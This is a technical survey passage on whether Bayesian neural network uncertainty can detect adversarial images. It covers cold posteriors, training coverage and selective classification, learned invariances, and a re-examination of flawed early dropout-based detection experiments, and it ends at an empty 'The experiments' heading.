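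Cooling the posterior, which means sampling at a temperature below 1, gives mixed results on corrupted inputs. In their first study, Izmailov and colleagues added heavy noise to MNIST digits. A single HMC sample classified about 20% of them correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network. Sampling at a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap. In a companion paper, they tried a temperature of 0.01 on a wider range of corruptions. Cooling improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on brightened and striped digits, and the average improvement over all corruptions was small.

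### Whether sharpening gives the detection back

If cooling goes so far that only one model remains, there is no disagreement left to detect. The question is whether a moderate temperature can restore confidence on ordinary inputs while the models still disagree about attacks.

The two-feature classifier shows how this can go wrong. Cooling multiplies the variance of a Gaussian posterior by *T*. The table gives the averaged confidence in class 1 for a clear ordinary input (feature 1 at 1), an ambiguous ordinary input (feature 1 at 0.2), and an input moved far from the data (feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 10).

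| Temperature | Clear input | Ambiguous input | Moved input | Models that predict class 0 for the moved input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.687 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.905 | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.986 | fewer than one in a million |

At a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.70 flags the moved input and neither of the ordinary ones. At a temperature of 0.1, any threshold that flags the moved input also flags the ambiguous one. Cooling has changed the order of the inputs, and no rescaling of the final score could do that. Cooling also brings no benefit on the ordinary inputs, because the data had already determined the weight that matters for them. Mutual information would still rank the moved input first at every temperature, but its value for that input falls from about 0.5 nats to about 0.005, where errors from sampling a limited number of models could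 easily hide it.

Cooling does damage because it sharpens the prior along with the likelihood. The posterior for the weight on feature 2 is just the prior, which cooling narrows. Raising only the likelihood to the power 1/*T* leaves that weight's spread unchanged and keeps the moved input at 0.687. Kapoor and colleagues found that sharpening the likelihood alone improves test performance as much as cooling the whole posterior. Their low-noise model is similarly meant to produce confidence on the training images without requiring it everywhere else.

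Sharpening the likelihood alone therefore looks like the better option for a detector, but the experiments on cold posteriors described here don't test it under attack. Wenzel and colleagues judge temperatures mainly by accuracy, by the probability given to the right labels and by calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues report their detection scores for unfamiliar images only at a temperature of 1. Kapoor and colleagues report that in an earlier study of clothing images by Fortuin and colleagues, cooling improved accuracy by about 0.25% and generally didn't improve the detection of unfamiliar images. Finding out whether sharpening weakens the detection of adversarial inputs would take ROC curves at several temperatures, with a fresh attack on the classifier at each one.

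## How training coverage and invariances limit justified confidence

Correcting a wrong assumption about label noise does not remove uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. If models that fit the data equally well assign different labels to an ordinary input, low confidence is warranted, and only more data or stronger assumptions can justify raising it.

### When the data settle a label

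A model is plausible if it belongs to a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers, and classifies every training point correctly. The training data cover a valid input if every plausible model gives it the same label, and the training coverage is the probability that they cover a random valid input. If some model in the class gives every valid input its true label, that model is plausible, so the label that all plausible models share on a covered input is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the set of covered inputs the maximal agreement set.

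Coverage depends on the model class as well as the data. Suppose inputs are single numbers and there are three training points: 1 in class 0, and 2 and 3 in class 1.

| Models allowed | Inputs that the data cover |
|---|---|
| Thresholds (class 1 above some cut-off) | everything up to 1 and everything from 2 upwards |
| Intervals (class 1 inside one interval) | everything up to 1 and everything from 2 to 3 |
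| Every possible function | 1, 2 and 3 |

Suppose the training data are three numbers, with 1 labelled negative and 2 and 3 labelled positive. If a classifier must label every number above some threshold positive and the rest negative, the examples determine the label of 1,000, which is far from all of them, but not of 1.5, which is half a unit from two of them. If the positive inputs can instead form any interval, the examples no longer determine the label of any input above 3. If the classifier can be any function, the examples determine only their own labels.

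A posterior makes the definition of coverage less strict because it weights the plausible models. If models holding 0.1% of the posterior disagree with the rest about an input, the data do not strictly cover that input, but the averaged prediction is still almost certain.

### Distance alone covers almost nothing

The cautious rule of trusting a label only close to a training point fails on the 500-dimensional spheres. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, and the closest two were 1.25 apart. The outer sphere is only 0.3 away from each of them, so a ball around a training point with a radius above 0.3 would contain points of the other class, while a smaller ball would contain none of the other sampled points.

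One can calculate how much of the inner sphere such a ball covers. Points at a distance of 0.3 lie at an angle of θ = 2 arcsin(0.15), about 0.30 radians, as seen from the centre. The share of the sphere within that angle is

$$\frac{\Gamma(250)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma(249.5)} \int_0^{\theta} \sin^{498}\varphi \; d\varphi \;\approx\; 10^{-265}$$

The number is so small because the ball is narrow in 499 directions at once, and 0.297 to the power of 499 is about 10⁻²⁶³. If half of the 1,000 training points are on the inner sphere, their balls together cover less than 10⁻²⁶² of it. A rule that accepts only points inside these balls would reject almost every validation point, because the nearest training point of the same class is typically about 1.3 away.

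Widening the balls until they reach the validation points doesn't help, because a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another random outer point but only about 1.64 from a random inner point. A nearest-neighbour classifier therefore fails on the outer sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* points out.

The same distances, used differently, are enough for a nearly perfect classifier. The method in that paper joins every pair of points closer than about 1.49. Inner points are about 1.41 apart, so they form one large cluster, while the outer points stay isolated. The method assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it joins the cluster. The share of points for which this fails shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

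### Why a model with 500 weights can still be fairly sure

Bekasov and Murray's model was less confident on validation data, at 0.976, which they attribute to distance from the training data. But no validation point is close to a training point, so it is puzzling that the confidence stayed so high.

Strict coverage cannot be the reason, because the model has practically none. Take any validation point *v* on the inner sphere and choose the weights

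$$w_i = 1 + k\left(v_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)$$

with *k* large enough that the sum of $w_i v_i^2$ is 1.5. For other random points on the inner sphere, the weighted sum of squares stays close to 1, because their large coordinates are in different places. For points on the outer sphere it stays close to 1.69. A boundary at 1.25 therefore classifies practically any set of 1,000 training points correctly but puts *v* in the wrong class. A similar construction works for points on the outer sphere.

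So every validation point has some plausible model that misclassifies it. But that model's weights have to line up with that particular point, and few of the models in the posterior do. As long as the sampled models are nearly certain of their own answers, the averaged probability of the right class is the share of models that are right, so averaging over validation points gives

$$1 - \text{mean validation confidence} \;\approx\; \text{mean error rate of the sampled models}$$

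A confidence of 0.976 means that a typical sampled model misclassifies about 2.4% of validation points, which is quite good for a model with 500 weights fitted to 1,000 examples.

Each of these models is fragile on its own. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, on the spheres, a model's error rate limits how far its errors can be from a typical point. By their estimate, a model that misclassifies 2.4% of the inner sphere has an error within about 0.1 of a typical point. The averaged prediction is much harder to fool because the models make their errors in different places.

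### One example in place of many

An invariance raises coverage by ruling out most of the models that disagree. If a model must give the same prediction for an input and every rotated copy of it, one labelled example settles the labels of all the copies. Gal and Smith describe this as an implicit enlargement of the training set. The data cover every valid input if each one can be produced from a training point by a label-preserving change built into the model. On the spheres, a rotation can move any point to any other point on the same sphere, so two training points are enough, one from each sphere.

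Weaker invariances also help, but by very different amounts. Reversing the signs of some coordinates or reordering the coordinates leaves a point's length unchanged. The table uses the earlier rule of trusting only balls of radius 0.3, with 500 training points on the inner sphere.

| Built-in invariance | Copies of each training point | Share of the inner sphere near a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | less than 10⁻²⁶² |
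| Sign reversals | about 10¹⁵⁰ | at most about 10⁻¹¹² |
| Sign reversals and reorderings | about 10¹²⁸⁴ | practically all |
| All rotations | infinitely many | all |

Sign reversals alone are far from enough to put a copy of a training point close to a new point, but adding reorderings achieves this even with a single training point. The nearest copy has its coordinates in the same order of size as the new point's. Two random points have nearly the same sorted list of coordinate sizes, so this copy is only about 0.1 away.

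Bekasov and Murray's model uses squared coordinates, so it is invariant to sign reversals, and its shared-mean prior also favors full rotation invariance.

### Networks, Bayesian networks and nearest neighbours

Gal and Smith compare several idealised models on the spheres, each trained on a finite set of points.

| Model | Without rotation invariance | With rotation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | can be confidently wrong on the spheres | right on the spheres, but can be confident far from them |
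| Bayesian network | no confident errors, but unsure about almost every new point | no confident errors, and sure everywhere on the spheres |
| Nearest neighbours that abstain beyond a set distance | no confident errors, but abstains on almost every new point | can cover the spheres if the distance itself ignores rotations |

The ordinary network with rotation invariance fails because its training data fix the prediction at only two lengths, 1 and 1.3. At a length of 5 it can output any prediction with any confidence. Gal and Smith point out that a third class for invalid inputs would have to contain every other length, and nobody can train on infinitely many lengths. A Bayesian network is supposed to become unsure at those lengths without training on examples of them.

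An RBF network's confidence falls with distance from stored reference points, and if it falls fast enough, the network belongs in the same category as the Bayesian network. Gal and Smith prefer the Bayesian approach to nearest neighbours partly because a single distance threshold can be too strict in one part of the input space and too loose in another, while a probability threshold means the same thing everywhere, provided the uncertainty is calibrated.

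These are arguments about idealised models, not measurements, and Bekasov and Murray's results do not fully match the table. Their 500-weight model had no rotation invariance, yet its predictions were fairly confident for most validation points. An idealised Bayesian network without invariances assumes almost nothing about unseen points, but this model assumes that the boundary is quadratic and aligned with the axes, which justifies most of its confidence.

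Nobody can list all the changes to a photograph that preserve its label, so Gal and Smith suggest using test accuracy to check coverage. If a model makes no errors on the data distribution, and each valid input has only one possible label, its predictions must be invariant to every label-preserving change, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. They take an accuracy above 99% on MNIST as evidence that their networks come close to this invariance.

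The logic is fine, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network was near-perfect, yet a random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 from the nearest point the network misclassified.

### Abstaining wherever plausible models disagree

The definition of coverage suggests a rule that answers on covered inputs and abstains on all others. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. A rule that answers on an input where two plausible models disagree cannot guarantee zero errors, because the model it contradicts might be the true one and the input might come up with positive probability.

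An attacker can't cause errors either, as long as the true model is in the class, because the shared label on a covered input is right no matter who chose the input. The cost is the share of ordinary inputs on which the rule abstains. With a finite class of |*F*| models and *m* training points, this share is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(|F| \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

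For 100 models, 10,000 training points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.72%. It falls quickly with the number of training points *m*, as 1/*m*, but grows in proportion to the number of models. The usual error bound for a classifier that always answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, each model puts exactly one input in class 1 and all the others in class 0. A training point from class 0 rules out only one model, so the label of every unseen input remains undetermined.

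An infinite set of models can have zero coverage. In another example, inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, one for each class, and the models are straight lines. However many training points there are, some line separates a new point from its neighbours on the arc while still classifying every training point correctly. Coverage is therefore zero, even though straight lines are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. The squared coordinates of points on the spheres behave in much the same way.

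The guarantees are better for some kinds of data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, coverage for linear classifiers approaches 1 as data accumulate. But the terms in their bound grow exponentially with the dimension, so the bound is not useful in 500 dimensions.

One practical test of coverage for linear classifiers is to add the new input to the training set with each label in turn and check whether a linear classifier can still separate the classes. If it can in both cases, the data don't cover the input.

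El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that their optimal rule differs from the common practice of thresholding a confidence score, which is what a posterior detector does. The detector answers even when a few models disagree, so it answers far more often but loses the optimal rule's guarantee. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the theory to noisy labels by requiring the classifier to match the best model in the class wherever it answers. Under a condition on the noise, the rejected region still shrinks as data accumulate, but the exact method is computationally hard.

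### Allowing a few errors on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, accept a small number of errors in order to bound rejections. Training inputs come from a distribution *P*. Test inputs can come from any other distribution *Q*, or from an attacker who has seen the trained classifier. The method receives the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

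Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier *h* in the ordinary way. It then searches the same class for a second classifier that agrees with *h* on every training point but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the test inputs. The true labelling rule is among the classifiers searched, so *h* can then be wrong on at most that share.

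A posterior sampler detects an attack only if some of the models it happens to draw disagree about it, while Rejectron searches for that disagreement directly. An attack that exploits a rare error could go undetected by 1,000 random models, but an exhaustive search of the class would catch it.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 501 for linear classifiers with 500 features and a constant term. With *n* training inputs and *n* test inputs, the error rate on *Q* is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on *P* at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for

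$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}$$

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes, no rate better than $\sqrt{d/n}$ is possible. When *P* and *Q* are the same and the classifier always answers, the error is only about *d*/*n*. The square-root limit applies to the sum of the error and rejection rates, but a classifier can lower one by raising the other. An error rate of order ε comes with a rejection rate of about *d*/(*n*ε).

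For a 500-feature linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to 5% would take about 29 million training examples and as many test inputs. Real performance can be much better than a worst-case bound, as the average confidence of 0.976 on the spheres suggests.

The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and doesn't change between training and testing. If the best classifier in the class misclassifies a share η of inputs, no method can always keep both errors and rejections below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

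#### Repeating one error

The unlabelled test inputs are necessary because an attacker who finds one error can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 almost identical copies of each image by slightly changing a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain when unsure, did very well when the test set contained unfamiliar capital letters, but it failed on the copies.

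A simplified version of the paper's method trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejected those that were clearly test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either test set and rejected few ordinary letters. The Bayesian detectors score each input separately, so they can't detect that the same image has arrived 3,000 times.

#### Inputs that arrive one at a time

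*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The classifier may abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, and it learns the true label after each round. Its measure of uncertainty starts with the probability that the remaining plausible models disagree about a random ordinary input, which is 1 minus the training coverage. It then adds the probabilities that these models can label two, three or more random inputs in every possible way.

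Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all these probabilities into a single number. Their method abstains if the number would stay high whichever label was right. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the number higher. Each mistake then reduces the number by a fixed factor, so there can't be many mistakes. If the distribution of ordinary inputs is known and the class has a VC dimension of 10, the method makes at most 480 mistakes on a million inputs and, on average, abstains on at most two ordinary ones.

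The results are much worse without knowing what ordinary inputs look like. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension *d*, against attackers who choose their inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues improved it to about $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions over *T* rounds, for any α from 0 up to 1, and proved that this is the best possible in general, apart from constant factors. With a million inputs and α = 1/2, this is on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 1,000*d* wrongful abstentions.

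Attackers who react to the classifier's answers are harder to handle. For linear classifiers with *p* features, the bound against these attackers includes a factor of $p^5$, which is about 3 × 10¹³ for 500 features.

Computation is another obstacle. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), later work shows that learning to abstain under arbitrary shifts falls in difficulty between ordinary learning from clean labels and learning when no model in the class fits perfectly. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a learner that decides whether to abstain on each input. It does this by taking a simpler learner, which accepts or rejects a whole test set, and running it on separate regions of the input space.

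### Where invariances come from

Designers build some invariances into the architecture. In a convolutional network, for example, shifting an object mostly just shifts the internal features, and later layers can discard the position. Such invariances hold even for inputs far from the training data, although only approximately in real networks.

Data augmentation is more flexible because anyone who can write a program to rotate or recolour images can use it. But it only encourages the model to treat the altered copies alike. Away from the training images, plausible models can still respond differently to the same rotation. Someone also has to choose which changes to make and over what range.

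A Bayesian can instead let the training data choose, by comparing marginal likelihoods. If η describes the invariance, for example the largest rotation that should leave the label unchanged, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(D \mid \eta) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w \mid \eta)\, dw$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed labels before it has learned from any of them. Unlike the training error, it can be better for a model with an invariance than for one without it, even when both fit the data equally well.

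On the spheres, for example, a model that treats every point's label as a separate coin toss gives 1,000 observed labels a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A rotation-invariant model has only two unknown labels, one for each sphere, and gives the same data a probability of 1/4. The data are therefore about 10³⁰⁰ times more probable under the invariant model. If two points on the same sphere had different labels, the invariant model would give the data a probability of zero.

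*Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied this principle to Gaussian processes. The method averages a function over random alterations of its input, which makes the function insensitive to those alterations. It then adjusts the distribution of alterations to increase an approximation of the marginal likelihood. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to neural networks, where it learns the distribution of alterations during training and needs no separate validation data.

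They estimate the integral with a Laplace approximation, which gave a badly wrong width for the posterior on the spheres and could give a wrong marginal likelihood in similar cases.

### When the invariance is wrong

An invariance that is too broad creates confident errors. Suppose that changing *x* into *x′* changes the true label, but that every model in the posterior ignores the change:

$$p(y \mid x', w) = p(y \mid x, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

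The averaged prediction, the predictive entropy and the mutual information are then the same for both inputs. If the classifier labels *x* correctly and confidently, it gives *x′* the same label with the same confidence, and that label is wrong. Better sampling of the posterior can't help, because the models in the posterior don't disagree about *x′*.

Ordinary networks have this weakness too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activations. They partly blame the usual training loss, which doesn't require a network to use all the evidence for a class when some of it is enough.

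Defences against small perturbations can make the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked image classifiers that keep the same prediction for every change up to a certain size, in some cases provably. They found changes within that size that altered the class according to human labellers but not the classifiers' predictions. The spheres show why this can happen. A classifier whose prediction is constant within 0.4 of every inner training point must misclassify the outer points directly above them, which are only 0.3 away.

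Learning the invariance from data doesn't remove the danger, because the marginal likelihood penalises an invariance only if the training labels contradict it. Suppose the labels on the spheres were swapped inside a small cap that contains one point in a million. A training set of 1,000 points would miss the cap 99.9% of the time. The data would still favour full rotation invariance by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰, so even if both models had equal prior weight, the model without the invariance would have almost no posterior weight. Every point in the cap would be misclassified with high confidence and almost no mutual information, and an attacker who knew about the cap could use any of them. A single correctly labelled training example from inside the cap would reduce the invariant model's likelihood to zero.

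## Early detection results on image networks and their re-examination

Researchers began testing uncertainty as a detector on image networks in 2017, a year before the experiment on the spheres. They attacked Bayesian or roughly Bayesian networks and checked whether the networks' uncertainty was higher on the altered images than on ordinary ones. The attacks aimed only to change the predicted class and did nothing to keep the uncertainty low. The early results were encouraging, but researchers later re-examined the code and traced several of them to mistakes in the experiments.

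### Dropout variance and feature density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold and measured two possible signs of this. One was a density estimate in the network's last hidden layer. If φ(*x*) stands for the activations of that layer, and $X_t$ for the training images of the class *t* that the network predicts for *x*, the density is

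$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum is large when many training images of the predicted class have activations similar to the input's, and σ sets how similar they must be. For a few MNIST digits under an iterative attack, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the label changed.

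An image that ends up close to the training images of the wrong class will pass this test, so Feinman and colleagues added dropout variance, the softmax variance over 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

The experiments used the fast gradient sign method and three stronger attacks. The basic iterative method repeats the same kind of step many times. The saliency-map attack changes two pixels at a time, picking those that most favour a chosen wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that balances the size of the change against the attack's success.

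A logistic regression on both measures reached an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, and between 0.85 and 0.93 across several standard tasks. The harmless images in this test included noisy ones, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging noise. These scores are for the two measures combined, so they don't show how much the dropout variance contributed.

The result also depends on how far the attack goes. An attacker using the basic iterative method can stop as soon as the label changes or keep going, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how confident the wrong answer should be. An image that has barely crossed the class boundary is easy to flag because the network's prediction is nearly even, but one pushed further may not be. Feng and colleagues recount that an attack designed with the detector in mind later defeated it.

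### Four Bayesian methods on handwritten digits

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximations to the posterior on MNIST. Two were variational methods, one with a separate Gaussian for each weight and one that allows correlations within each layer. The others were Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a Gaussian for each weight as training examples arrive.

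The experiments used the fast gradient sign method to attack each network, with 100 sampled models, and measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio. The variation ratio is the share of sampled models that do not predict the most common class, so it is 0.30 if 70 of 100 models predict "3".

All three measures rose as the attack grew stronger, including when Rawat and colleagues made the altered images using a separate, ordinary network. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be considered for detecting adversarial inputs.

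Rawat and colleagues drew a cautious conclusion, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger one. They plotted the uncertainties but reported no AUC or false-alarm rate. Random noise raised the uncertainty in much the same way as the attack did. They took this as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as far from the training data, but it also means that a detector might flag images that are merely noisy.

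The uncertainty estimates also failed to flag some meaningless images. Rawat and colleagues generated images by drawing all the pixels jointly from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training images. The dropout network classified many of them with high confidence. Probabilistic backpropagation was highly sensitive to even tiny adversarial changes, yet it was highly confident about these images and about another kind of noise.

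Feng and colleagues point out that the attack was weak. Because it takes only one step, it includes no check on whether the network has become confident in the wrong answer.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal moved to realistic photographs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new output layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. At prediction time they ran 20 passes per image, and only the new part was random. The learned features were fixed, as in Bekasov's last-layer test on the spheres.

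The harmless images were test photographs and copies of them with added noise. The attacks were the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and the momentum iterative method. The table gives the AUC of each score and the largest change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Largest change | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Labels changed, dropout |
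|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| Single step | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| Single step | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |

Only the mutual information score was of any use against the iterative attacks. Against the single-step attack it performed close to chance, and its AUC fell to 0.497 and 0.491 when Smith and Gal counted only the images whose label had changed. They suspect this poor performance is linked to the attack's low success rate but did not establish that.

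The entropy of the dropout network had an AUC of 0.071 on the first attack, so the network was more certain about the attacked image in 93% of pairs. Flagging images with unusually low entropy instead would have given an AUC of 0.929, far better than that of mutual information. But this would be a poor defence, because an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack a little earlier.

Smith and Gal blame the dataset, which they think contains many pictures that are ambiguous to the network. Such pictures have high entropy but low mutual information, which is consistent with the scores.

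Their attack success rates don't support their further conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. With the maximum change set to 5, the basic iterative method changed 90.0% of the dropout network's labels but only 75.7% of the ordinary network's. The dropout network was also less accurate to begin with, perhaps because its dropout rate was high.

### Where dropout is confident about nonsense

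Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty on MNIST to see where dropout fails. They used an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space, so each point on the map decodes into an image. Close to the training digits, the map looked reasonable. Further out, it had "holes" where the network was very confident although the decoded images were meaningless, such as a scribble it classified as a "2".

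Gal and Smith drew the same map for HMC and found no such holes. The two methods mostly agreed, but dropout's mutual information was zero in some places where HMC's was not.

They used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It lays a grid over the map, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the confident points furthest from any training digit. The network's confidence was above 0.9 on about 76% of the resulting images, compared with 60% for a gradient attack that also aimed to make meaningless images. They generated only 15 images, so the difference means little, but the holes are clearly easy to find.

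The explanation lies partly in how variational methods, including dropout, measure closeness to the posterior. They choose the approximation *q* that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\, dw$$

The penalty becomes very large if *q* gives weight to parameter settings that the posterior practically rules out, because this makes the ratio inside the logarithm huge. Settings that the posterior favours but *q* leaves out add nothing to the integral, because *q* is zero there.

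Suppose a posterior over one parameter has two equal peaks, at −10 and 10, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. An approximation that matches one peak exactly and leaves out the other has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. A single wide Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a penalty of about 18, because it puts most of its weight where the posterior has almost none. The method therefore settles on one peak and excludes the models at the other, so a meaningless image that those models would have labeled differently still gets a confident label.

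Training several dropout networks from different starting points is a simple remedy, since they may settle on different peaks. On MNIST, four such networks lowered the success rate of the momentum iterative method from 37% to 26% when the largest allowed change was 0.1, and from 91% to 79% when it was 0.175. The map also had fewer holes.

Gal and Smith then tried this on cats and dogs with a different network, a variant of VGG13 with dropout before every convolution. Using mutual information, a single dropout network had an AUC of 0.63 and an ensemble of five had 0.77. For successful attacks only, the figures were 0.61 and 0.74. (The paper is inconsistent about which attack this was. The text names the single-step method and the table's caption the momentum iterative one.)

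An ensemble gives every network the same weight, so it matches the posterior only if the posterior's peaks are about equally probable and training finds each about equally often. Smith and Gal say nothing guarantees this.

### Three faults in the cats-and-dogs experiment

Feng and colleagues checked the code Smith and Gal published for the ResNet experiment and found three mistakes, each of which can make a detector look better than it is.

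A batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and spread of the current batch of images during training, and should use fixed values afterwards. The code left these layers in training mode, so each prediction depended on the other images in the batch. This mistake is easy to make because Monte Carlo dropout needs the dropout layers to stay in training mode.

The code also evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The batch statistics therefore affected the uncertainty of all images of one kind together, and the detector could separate the groups by this shared effect. In real use, an attacked image would arrive among ordinary ones, so the detector could not rely on this effect.

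The noisy photographs had pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. Pixels of 90 and 180 both became 1, and negative values became 0. This destroyed most of the content and left the noisy images looking much alike, and their mutual information was very low. The evaluation counted these images as harmless, so letting them pass was scored as correct.

Noisy images among the harmless ones could change the AUC substantially. Suppose half of the harmless images were noisy and all of these scored below every attacked image. The AUC against the noisy half would be 1, and the overall AUC would be the average of the AUCs for the two halves. An overall AUC of 0.728 would then imply 0.456 for the clean photographs, slightly worse than guessing. The true proportions may differ, but the noisy images alone can make the detector look useful. Feng and colleagues found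 that repairing only the batch normalisation strengthened this effect, so fixing that one mistake would have made the detector look even better.

Standard attack software is designed to take a network's raw outputs and apply the softmax itself, but the dropout network had already applied it. A second softmax turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, and with ten classes it turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. This distorts the loss that the attack uses, which can weaken the attack. A weaker attack tends to leave an image nearer the class boundary, where the prediction is less certain and the image is easier to detect.

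This last fault may have mattered less for classifying cats and dogs than for ten-class problems. With two classes, the distorted loss still falls whenever the probability of the correct class rises, so its gradient points in the same direction as the proper loss's gradient. An attack that uses only the gradient's direction takes the same steps with either loss, unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

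With the faults corrected, Feng and colleagues had the classifier reject the most uncertain images first and measured its accuracy on the rest. If the detector works, it rejects attacked images early, so accuracy should rise as more images are rejected. Instead, accuracy stayed flat or fell, even under the ten-step attack that Smith and Gal had meant to use, and mutual information did no better than entropy. Under a 40-step attack, the detector rejected clean images before attacked ones.

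Feng and colleagues did not compute a corrected AUC to compare with 0.728, and they re-examined only the ResNet experiment. Gal and Smith's ensemble experiment used the same set-up, so its improvement from 0.63 to 0.77 needs the same checks before anyone relies on it.

### Whether averaging cancels the attacker's gradient

A related claim is that a Bayesian network doesn't need to detect gradient attacks, because averaging leaves them without a gradient to follow. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, stated this as a theorem about very large networks with unlimited data. For almost every point *x* on the data manifold,

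$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

where *L* is the loss. With unlimited data, every sampled network has zero loss on the whole manifold, so the loss can't change along it. Any gradient that remains must point straight off the manifold. Carbone and colleagues then show that for every network with such a gradient, another one agrees with it on all valid inputs and has exactly the opposite gradient. If the prior treats the two alike, they cancel.

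The two-feature classifier from earlier is a small example of this. All its data lie on the line where feature 2 is zero. One sampled model has a weight of 1 on that feature and another has −1, so each has a slope in that direction, but their average slope is zero.

Networks with the gradients *v* and −*v* must be equally common for their average to be zero. If three networks had the gradient *v* and only one had −*v*, the average would still be half of *v*. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this gap in the argument by describing the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. They prove it for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the manifold is flat.

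Their proof uses the fact that such networks become Gaussian processes. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. For common kernels, these values depend on distances or inner products. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, a small step perpendicular to it leaves every inner product with a training point unchanged and changes the distances only to second order. So the mean prediction has no slope in that direction, however few training points there are.

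The manifold of real images is presumably curved, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately, because for many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction. In any case, the individual networks still have gradients, and an attacker could fool each network separately.

The theorem covers only gradients at points on the manifold. An attacker can start from a slightly altered image, where the gradient need not be zero, or use a method that doesn't use gradients. The theorem also offers no protection against errors on valid inputs, like those on the spheres, because it assumes there are none.

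#### The experiments

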